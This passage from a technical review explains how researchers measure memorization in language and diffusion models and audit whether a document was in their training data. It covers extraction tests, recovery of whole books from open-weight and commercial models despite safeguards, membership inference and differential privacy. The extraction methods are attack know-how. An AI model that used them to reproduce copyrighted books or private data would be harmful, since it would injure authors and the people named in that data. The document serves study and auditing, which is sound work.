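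Near-duplicates are common in real data. In SlimPajama, a public corpus whose compilers had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 versions that differ from it by about a tenth. If each of these adds 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and the effects add up in the same way at that scale, together they would have the effect of 1,800 exact copies. Studies that relate memorization to the number of exact copies in a corpus therefore leave out much of what causes it.

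A model can even recite a text that never appeared verbatim in its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment and found that their model completed 74.4% of such sequences word for word. Finding no exact match in a corpus is therefore weak evidence that the model produced the text without relying on similar texts in the corpus.

### Models whose training data are secret

The largest Hubble models were trained on 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth as many as Llama 3. The direction of the effects may well be the same in commercial models, but a threshold such as 16 copies doesn't apply to them, because it depends on the size of the model and the corpus and on the training schedule. When a company keeps its data secret, outsiders don't know how many copies or near-copies of a book the model was trained on, or at what point in training, and they can't train the same model again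 without the book.

A company can plant canaries in its own model's training data, and Google published such tests for PaLM 2. But Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against applying the results to other training records without first varying how the canaries appear in training and in the test.

Writers outside the company can also plant items by hiding random sequences, called copyright traps, in their web pages. They later check whether a new model assigns these sequences a higher probability than similar ones they never published. Earlier traps needed up to 1,000 repetitions, and companies that remove duplicates from their data may delete them without noticing. Shilov and colleagues therefore proposed varying each copy slightly. A trap that works is good evidence that the company trained on the page, but not that anyone can recover the page's own text, which may have appeared only once.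 Writers also can't use this method for a book that the model has already trained on without a trap.

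## Text and images extracted from released models

The most direct way to test a model that has already trained on a book is to prompt it and check whether it reproduces the text. This shows whether the text can be recovered, and outsiders can do it without controlling the training data. Since 2020, researchers have recovered text and images from both published and commercial models. They have extracted almost all of a few novels, but only a quotation or two from some other books.

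### Three ways to test a passage

The standard test, called discoverable extraction, prompts the model with 50 tokens of a training text (the prefix) and has it generate 50 more by greedy decoding. The test succeeds only if the output exactly matches the next 50 tokens of the real text (the suffix). Researchers usually consider 50 tokens, or about 37 words, long enough to make a coincidental match unlikely, though only a comparison with unseen text can confirm that.

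This test can miss text that the model often produces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given a passage from the novel, Llama 1 13B produced a greedy continuation that differed slightly from the book, so the passage failed the test. But under random sampling, the model would produce Fitzgerald's exact words about once in seven tries.

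Probabilistic extraction measures the probability that a model will generate the last 50 tokens of a 100-token passage when given the first 50. Researchers can calculate it by running the whole passage through the model once, without sampling. The calculation usually assumes that the model picks each token from the 40 most probable ones, so the probability is zero if even one of the last 50 tokens is outside that group. The usual cut-off for success is 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. To reach it, the 50 tokens need an average probability of about 0.87 each, because 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.001.

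The near-verbatim version also counts continuations that differ from the suffix by a few added, missing or changed tokens, typically up to five. Its score is the total probability of all these near-copies. Nobody can calculate that total directly because there are too many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than 10¹² variants with just one or two tokens changed. Reliably estimating a total near 0.1% by sampling would take about 100,000 tries.

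Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, which extends several continuations by one token at each step and keeps the 20 most probable results. Adding up the probabilities of the near-copies it finds gives a minimum for the total probability of all near-copies. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, while the exact text and its near-copies together had at least 71.6%.

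### The first extractions

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They generated a large number of samples and picked out 1,800 that they suspected were memorized, for example because GPT-2 assigned them a much higher probability than another model did. More than 600 were verbatim training text, including one that contained a person's name, address and telephone number. Many people had assumed that such models memorized very little, because GPT-2 predicted new text almost as well as its training text.

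Some of the extracted strings appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 still processed each of them more than once, because training made about twelve passes over the data and a string could occur many times in the same document.

Researchers next extracted training images from diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a caption. Different noise normally produces different pictures, even with the same caption, so nearly identical pictures can be a sign that the model is reproducing a training image. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 500 pictures for each of 350,000 captions and looked for captions where at least ten of the pictures were nearly identical. They recovered more than a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable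 Diffusion and Google's Imagen together, including company logos and photographs of people.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" counted only near-identical images. It excluded Stable Diffusion's output for the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", which was recognizable as Obama but didn't closely match any training image. The prompts used for extraction were captions of the most heavily duplicated images in the training set, so the result is weak evidence of how often a typical image can be recovered.

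*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported that $200 worth of queries to ChatGPT produced more than 10,000 different passages of verbatim training text. The longest was over 4,000 characters, and the passages included complete poems such as "The Raven".

These studies established that extraction was possible, but the text studies collected whatever the models produced, so they couldn't show how much of a particular book a model would reproduce. Tests of particular works have since replaced them. Work on images has moved partly to customized generators, which people make by training an existing model further on a few pictures. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to recover those pictures from customized models posted online by their makers. The counts from 2023 are for older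 models and can't be assumed to hold for current image generators.

### Two hundred books in fourteen models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked only half the books at random, and the rest included works by authors suing Meta and some popular and obscure titles, so the results don't give a reliable rate for the whole collection.

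For each book, they applied the probabilistic test to a 100-token window, moved the window ten characters forward and tested again. *The Great Gatsby* needed about 27,000 tests. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one successful suffix. The table gives coverage for two books at three cut-offs. At the 50% cut-off, a suffix counts only if the model would produce it at least half the time.

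| Model | Book | 1% cut-off | 10% cut-off | 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
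| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the usual cut-off of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the 200 books were more like *M. Butterfly*, from which no model produced much beyond the copyright notice. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for most books, though above 10% for many.

The results also varied between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books, while DeepSeek V1 67B covered 3.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 5.8%. The makers of DeepSeek and Qwen haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, so their models may have trained on fewer copies of the book, or only on quotations from it. Among Llama models of similar size, newer ones usually memorized more of a given book. The use of Books3 can't explain the difference between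 Llama 1 and Llama 3.1, since Meta trained both on it.

To check their method, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on novels published in 2025, which Llama 3.1 could not have trained on. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every suffix had a probability below one in 10¹⁵, except in the copyright notice and popular quotations. The successes on older books are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

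High coverage doesn't show that someone without the book could get it from the model, because each test supplies 50 tokens of the real text to get the next 50. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to generate *Harry Potter* continuously from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first line, and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time. Each new prompt consisted of up to 3,000 tokens of the model's own earlier output. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they added a heading such as "CHAPTER THREE" and continued.

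The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and the marking of italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The opening words were six tokens, which can carry about 100 bits, and the chapter headings added very little. Cooper and colleagues tried a few openings and settings before this worked, and that choice adds a few more bits. The 77,000-word novel would still take about 850,000 bits if compressed to 23% of its original size, as assumed earlier for a novel. Nearly all of that information must have come from the weights.

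### Near-copies that an exact test misses

*Harry Potter* came out with small changes, and so do many shorter passages. In their near-verbatim study, Cooper and colleagues compared four versions of the test on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B. These are the shares of passages they could extract:

| | Exact matches only | Up to five tokens different |
|---|---|---|
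| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic, 0.1% cut-off | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test found less than a quarter as many passages as the most inclusive one. Every version of the test found almost none in Wikipedia text written after the model was trained, so looser matching alone doesn't explain the extra passages.

For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages failed the exact probabilistic test but passed the near-verbatim one. In 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero. The differences were often trivial. In one passage, the near-copy differed only by a space beside a dash and had a probability of about 78%. This may be because the model trained on several editions of the novel with different punctuation. An exact test can therefore fail because the researcher's file is spaced differently from the copy the model learned.

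The number of such passages rose from 76 in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 to 1,606 in the 70-billion-weight version, so exact tests missed much more in the larger model. For OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, by contrast, larger models put slightly more of the probability on the exact text. Cooper and colleagues don't know why the pattern differed.

### Books recovered from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model through a website or programming interface usually keep its weights private. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the probability that the model will generate a given passage, and have to rely on its output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Safeguards did not always prevent these models from reproducing books.

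Eleven of the thirteen books were under copyright in the United States: the first and fourth Harry Potter novels, *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *The Catcher in the Rye*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code*, *The Hunger Games*, *Catch-22* and *The Duchess War*. The other two were *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the success rate would probably be lower for books chosen at random.

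| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first *Harry Potter* recovered | 95.8% | 4.0% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| Longest passage, first *Harry Potter* (words) | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| Longest passage, *Frankenstein* (words) | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| Longest passage, *The Hobbit* (words) | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| Longest passage, *A Game of Thrones* (words) | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

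Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of each of four books: the first *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. It produced at least 32% of each of three others. Most combinations of model and book yielded 10% or less, though the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words.

Ahmed and colleagues counted text as recovered only if it was a near-verbatim passage with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. Gaps of up to ten words could separate the matching stretches, but the words in the gaps didn't count. The only text they supplied from the book was a short piece of its opening, so the models had to produce the rest by continuing their own output.

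They also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and none of the models could continue its opening. This is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, because they also couldn't continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3. The length of the extracted passages is much better evidence, since no one has plausibly explained how a model could produce 9,000 nearly matching words by guessing.

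The figures can't be used to rank the four models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly reported the best run. They could also test only the models available at the time. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by late November 2025, and all four models are now more than a year old, so nobody can infer from these results how much a current model would reproduce.

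The 2025 and 2026 measurements of language models described so far in this section all come from papers Cooper co-authored, so they largely represent one group's methods. Other researchers can repeat the tests on Llama and OLMo 2, because the weights are public. The commercial results are harder to check, since companies change and withdraw their models.

### How a "share of a book" depends on the method

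The figures of 96% of *Harry Potter* for Llama 3.1 70B and 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet measure different things. The Llama figure is the share of the text that the model can reproduce in short pieces when given the real text before each piece. The Claude figure is the share that appeared in order in one long output after a single short opening.

A third kind of percentage, coverage, is much easier to inflate. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* further trained commercial and open-weight models and reported coverage of up to 85–90% for some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects mainly that this figure counts any run of five or more matching words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* prompted each model with a detailed summary of every excerpt and generated 100 outputs per excerpt, so it searched about a hundred times as much text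 as the book contains. A short run could come from common phrasing or from words in the summary.

The paper excluded matches that repeated five or more words of the prompt, but a model can still rearrange the names and events in a summary into a sentence from the book. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction. The objection to the 85–90% figure is sound, because that figure doesn't separate long matches from short ones. The objection doesn't settle how much of those books the models had memorized.

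### Why neither general claim is right

Authors suing AI companies have described language models as machines that store copies of their works, which the companies deny. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages at the 0.1% cut-off, but the same model can reproduce nearly all of *1984*. The low average would therefore be misleading if a company cited it as evidence that its model stores almost nothing. If "store" means that someone can recover the text, that one book is enough to refute the claim that models store no training data.

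Models can't store everything they train on, because the weights have room for only a small fraction of the training data, according to the capacity estimates. The low figures for *Sandman Slim* can't establish this, since failure to recover a book doesn't prove that it is absent from the weights.

Because recoverability varies, a result for one chapter may not hold for the next, or for another work by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but some long stretches could not be recovered even with 800-token prompts. An accurate claim about recoverability therefore has to specify the model, the text and the test.

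### Text that nobody has recovered

An extraction may fail because of the prompt, even if the model has memorized the text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A longer prompt can also make any text easier to predict, but the same change did not make the 2025 novel extractable, so most of the increase probably reflects memorization that the shorter prompts missed.

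Refusals can also hide text. The 4.0% of *Harry Potter* extracted from GPT-4.1 came entirely from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. Separate tests on later chapters of the books in the study recovered more text. The weights may therefore hold much more than the 4.0% that one test extracted.

Some memorized text is too improbable to sample in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author that was not in Llama 3.1 70B's training data. After they removed quotations from older works, the model assigned no passage in the later book as high a probability as the passages that make up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. They take this as evidence that the model memorized those passages. But only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹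 would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing once, which at a thousand tries per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Extracting text from a model doesn't identify the document the model learned it from. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4 reproduced four short parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, although its makers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. All four were widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model evidently memorized the words, but probably from sources other than the book.

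Extraction also does not show how the weights encode a text. Lemley and Cooper write only that the weights encode an extracted work "in some form". Even the continuous recovery of *Harry Potter* could come from either local or superposed storage, since the four-unit memory recalls its patterns perfectly even though they share every weight.

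## Auditing a model for the presence or absence of a document

Language models can complete whole sentences that were never in their training data, just as Network A, the small network of 1990, classified "Cats have legs" as true without being trained on it. To judge how strongly a reproduced text indicates that a model was trained on it, an auditor has to know how often the same procedure succeeds on text outside the training data.

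### Text that models complete after its removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25, which it did for 151,598 sequences. They then removed every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the removed sequences.

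The deletion had missed many near-copies. Liu and colleagues checked a few randomly chosen sequences that the new model could still complete, and found near-copies of every one in the original data. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch sharing even five consecutive tokens with a target, cut the share of sequences the model could still complete to about 1%. Those remaining sequences were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that stretch. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with only exact copies deleted, many of the sequences they started from were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

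Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They took texts too recent for existing models to have seen, such as a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and made many altered copies of each. In one test, each token in a copy had a 50% chance of being swapped for a random one. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 500 million weights could complete the original word for word.

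Liu and colleagues argue only that one can't define "in the training data" by shared runs of tokens. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues answer the broader claim that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They attribute this claim to both Liu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues argue that near-copies of a text count as the text, so a model that completes a sequence after training on near-copies has memorized it. On their definition, a passage is outside the training data only if the data held nothing within a chosen distance of it, such as five changed tokens.

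This deals with most of the deletion experiment but not with the altered copies. A 50-token passage with half its tokens replaced differs from the original by about 25 tokens, so a five-token limit would class the original as unseen even though the model learned it from those copies. In both experiments, the wording reached the weights through training. But a completion doesn't show which file the wording came from, as with the quotations that Phi 4 reproduced.

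### The matched comparison, step by step

The Roman numerals are a different problem, because a model may predict them easily whether or not it trained on them. Cooper and colleagues handle such cases with a matched comparison, which measures how high a score predictability alone can produce. Cooper objects that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* ran no such comparison, so nobody can tell how much of its 85–90% is false positives. The procedure has four steps.

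1. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to test, and collect N controls. Controls are passages that the same selection rule would pick but that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training ended.
2. Fix the prompt, the decoding rule, the scoring method and the acceptable false-positive rate α before looking at any scores. The score is usually the generation probability.
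3. Score all the candidates and controls in exactly the same way.
4. For each candidate s, calculate the p-value below, and claim memorization only if it is no higher than α.

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Statisticians call this a conformal test. If the candidate beats all 19 of 19 controls, p is 1/20, or 5%. With 5,000 controls and α set at 0.1%, the candidate has to beat the fifth-highest control. The p-value can't go below 1/5,001, or about 0.02%, so a stronger claim requires more controls.

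The guarantee assumes exchangeability. If the candidate was not in the training data, its score must behave like one more draw from the controls, so that reshuffling all 5,001 scores would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The candidate is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 5,001, so its probability of ranking in the top five is 5/5,001. This holds regardless of how the model works, and even if the prompt includes the text and asks the model to repeat it, because such a prompt raises the controls' scores as much as the candidate's.

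Exchangeability can fail in two ways. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the auditor will make too many false claims. If some controls quote text that the model saw, the threshold is too high and the auditor will miss real memorization. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls, and removing those 12 raised their estimate of the share of passages memorized from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest threshold.

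The false-positive rate also applies to one candidate at a time. An auditor who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1% should expect about five false claims. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of passages. With this correction and 5,000 controls, an auditor can test at most 250 passages while keeping the risk of any false claim below 5%.

### Why short passages mislead

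Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages dated 2021 to 2023 from its training data and 5,000 from 2024 as controls. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue by greedy decoding. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages. The floor, meaning the false-positive rate that the controls could certify, was 1.84%. Someone testing only training passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorized. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the training passages, against a floor of 0.04%. Even that floor came from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

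Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, so Cooper and colleagues also scored the endings by generation probability. To keep false positives to 0.1%, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95, while a 50-token ending needed only about 0.000009. The usual cut-off of 0.1% for 50-token passages was about a hundred times stricter than necessary for this model and this kind of text. The model reproduces long endings less often, but each reproduction is much stronger evidence of memorization. After subtracting the expected false positives, they estimated that the model had detectably memorized 2.64% of the 50-token endings and 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

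### Memorized text that is too improbable to sample

The conformal test doesn't apply when an auditor asks about one particular book, because the auditor isn't sampling from a population. Cooper and colleagues instead compared *The Da Vinci Code* with the later Dan Brown novel described earlier, and three other books with later ones by the same authors. They took the highest score of any passage of the author's own new prose in the later book, rounded it up to a power of ten, and used that as the threshold.

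For *The Da Vinci Code*, this threshold was 10⁻²¹. It is so small because it applies to the product of 50 token probabilities. A passage reaches it if the model gives the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.38, the fiftieth root of 10⁻²¹. The table shows how much of each book scores above its threshold in Llama 3.1 70B.

| Book | Threshold | Average per token | Share of the book above the threshold |
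|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 0.38 | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.29 | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.33 | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.33 | a single passage |

A passage needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.81 per token, to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* reaches that level. Passages between 0.38 and 0.81 per token are memorized, and someone who already has the book can confirm that the model depends on their wording, but someone without it would be very unlikely to get them by sampling. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if it clears the memorization threshold and appears within a stated number of attempts.

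The limit of 100,000 samples is only illustrative, and it assumes random sampling. Counting near-copies raises the extractable share from 12.3% to 18.7%. Beam search, which uses about as much compute as 20 samples, also recovered the exact wording of some passages that 100,000 samples would probably have missed. These passages cover 1.8% of the book.

The thresholds for books have no certified error rate. Each is the maximum from one control book, and another novel by Brown might contain a more predictable paragraph. A single passage just above the threshold is therefore weak evidence. The conclusion about the book as a whole is much safer, because 55.6% of the book still passes when the threshold is 100,000 times higher. Some books also have no good control. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an auditor would have to use recent mysteries by other authors and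 say so.

### Membership inference

A document can change a model without the model memorizing any of it well enough to pass these tests. Membership inference looks for smaller traces, using a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data that doesn't require the model to reproduce anything. The simplest version checks whether the model gives the document an unusually high probability. Some documents are easy to predict anyway, so stronger versions also score the document under reference models, which are similar models trained with or without it.

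Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training document above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Several earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 for large language models, but their comparisons were badly matched because they used older documents as training data and documents from after the training cutoff as unseen data. A test can separate those two groups by topic or by the dates they mention. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Debeshee Das and colleagues in which simple classifiers that did not use the model beat the best published tests on several of these benchmarks.

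*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched documents inside and outside the training data by word frequencies, and where possible by date and quality. A classifier that looked only at the words then had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance. With this matching, the best of 18 membership tests averaged 0.68 on the OLMo 2 models. When the groups were deliberately mismatched, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that the existing tests it ran got no statistically significant result on cleanly separated data, but it left out the strongest tests because they took too much compute.

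In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran one of the strongest membership inference attacks, which test whether a document was in a model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights and used 128 reference models for each test. For each document, they compared the audited model's score with the scores from reference models that had trained on it and from those that hadn't. When models trained on each document once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Ten passes over the data raised it to 0.80 for one model. A later version of the paper, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), adds that many verdicts on single documents are no more stable than a coin flip, because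 they change with the random choices made in training.

Banaei and colleagues repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, which covers 50 billion tokens, with a small part of the data replaced. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they picked one at random to insert. The developer's released model was an even better reference, because it was trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

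Inserting a new document once raised the natural logarithm of each token's probability by an average of 0.022. Over 50 tokens that adds up to 1.1, which makes a passage about three times as probable. A passage that had a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ would still never appear in practice, so the document is no more recoverable than before, even though the model depends on it.

Even with this reference, the AUC was only 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test identified 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined version identified 8.8%. If 100 out of 10,000 suspected documents were in the training data, the main test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag 99. Tests without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. That fits the results of Shi and colleagues, who found scores of about 0.6 for ordinary pre-training text and a higher average only because they included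 curated mathematics problems.

Training on some documents also makes similar ones more probable. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted gained 0.042 per token because the team had inserted other papers from the same archive. This is more than the 0.023 that a paper gained from its own insertion. So if a new model handles a researcher's paper much better than the old one, she has no good reason to conclude that the new model trained on it.

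Collections are much easier to test than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues' test would detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% false-positive rate. A publisher might pair published articles with similar ones it never released. But achieving this with 13 pairs requires the ideal reference model, which no outsider has. An auditor would need 14 pairs with a reference model retrained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the released model from before the final training stage. For many commercial models, no such reference is available, and the owners may not disclose token probabilities.

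A positive result doesn't mean that anyone can recover the document. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their test rated most likely to be in one model's training data. The model had been trained on 713 of them, and the easiest of those to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts.

### Why a failed search says little about absence

Llama 3.1's training data included *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder. Yet in Cooper and colleagues' comparison, its passages scored about the same as those of a Finder novel that wasn't in the training data. An auditor who didn't know what the training data contained might have reported that *Killer Instinct* was absent.

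A negative result is stronger evidence of absence when the test detects a larger share of the documents that are present. If an auditor initially gives a document a 50% chance of having been in the training data, a negative result from the 3.8% test should lower that probability only to 49.3%. A negative result from the collection test, which catches 80% of cases, should lower it to about 17%. However, the 80% applies to documents used in the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. A document's effect fades as training continues. Documents inserted early in that stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, so the test would probably miss more documents from earlier stages.

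A developer that has kept its training data can search it directly, which gives much better evidence of what the data contains. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 terabytes for any run of 40 or more words that matched a document they meant to treat as new, and replaced 156 documents as a result. They note that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. As the deletion experiment showed, the weights can still hold a text's wording even when the data contains no exact copy of it.

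### Differential privacy

A developer can also limit in advance how much any one item can affect the model. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Let M be a randomized training procedure, let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one item, and let S be any set of possible trained models. The procedure is differentially private if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

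Here ε limits how much the item can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the item has no effect on those probabilities. To keep the item's effect within these limits, the training procedure caps how far each item can move the weights in one step, then adds random noise to the combined update.

Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights released in September 2025, was trained with differential privacy, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, any test that wrongly flags an absent sequence 1% of the time can correctly flag a present one at most 7.4% of the time. The refined test did only slightly better, at 8.8%, on OLMo 2 1B, which had no such protection. But that figure is an average over many documents, whereas VaultGemma's limit holds for every sequence,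 including unusual ones that an ordinary model might memorize completely.

S can also be the set of models that give a particular passage a probability above 0.1%. If training without the passage would practically never produce such a model, then training with it has at most about a one in ten billion chance of producing one. Repeatedly failing to elicit the passage by prompting could not support a claim that strong, however many prompts were tried.

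The noise that hides single items also makes the model less accurate, because it obscures what the model is supposed to learn. Google reported that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models of similar size from roughly five years earlier.

The guarantee shows only that including a sequence in the training data makes little difference to the model, not that the sequence was absent. It also weakens for anything that spans several sequences, because ε grows in proportion to their number. A 100,000-word novel fills more than 130 sequences, which gives an ε above 260 and no useful bound. For the same reason, the model can still learn from a thousand pages that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

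An auditor cannot confirm the guarantee from the weights alone and has to examine the training code and records. However, a membership test that succeeds more often than the bound allows would show that the guarantee does not hold.

### What an auditor may report

Any finding applies to one model and one procedure, so the auditor should describe both, along with the controls.

| Outcome | What the auditor may report |
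|---|---|
| The model completes a short passage, and the auditor tested no controls | The model can produce these words. Whether it memorized them is unknown. |
| A passage clears a matched threshold and comes out within the stated number of attempts | The model memorized this wording, or something very close to it, and users can extract it. The source may be another copy. |
| A passage clears the threshold but is too improbable to sample | The model memorized the wording, but sampling is not a practical way to obtain it. |
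| A membership test flags one document | The odds that it was in the training data have risen by a stated factor, such as 3.8 for a test that flags 3.8% of training documents and 1% of others. This is no evidence that anyone can recover the text. |
| A membership test flags a collection | The model probably trained on at least part of the collection, with the stated risk of error. |
| Every test is negative | The tests did not detect the document. The auditor should add how often they miss documents known to be in the training data, or that this rate is unknown. |
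| Records confirm differentially private training | No single item of the stated size could have changed the model by more than the stated bound, whether or not it was in the data. |

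## Locating and editing single items inside the weights

Researchers have to work on the weights directly, instead of testing the model's output, to find out where an item is stored and whether they can remove it without disturbing others. Some have reconstructed training images from the weights of small networks. Others have changed a single fact in a language model, or tried to remove memorized text while keeping the model's general abilities.

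### Training images as terms in a sum

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered training photographs from small networks that had learned only to sort them into two classes. These networks can't output photographs, so the researchers had to reconstruct them from the weights.

They relied on a theorem about where training ends up. It covers two-class networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and the total itself otherwise, with no biases after the first layer. Suppose that such a network classifies every training example correctly and that training continues indefinitely in very small steps. The weights keep growing, but their proportions settle, and apart from overall scale they come to satisfy

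θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(x₁) + λ₂y₂∇Φ(x₂) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(xₙ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of example xᵢ. The gradient ∇Φ(xᵢ) lists how much the network's output for xᵢ changes when each weight changes slightly. The multiplier λᵢ is never negative and is zero except for examples on the margin, the ones the network comes closest to misclassifying.

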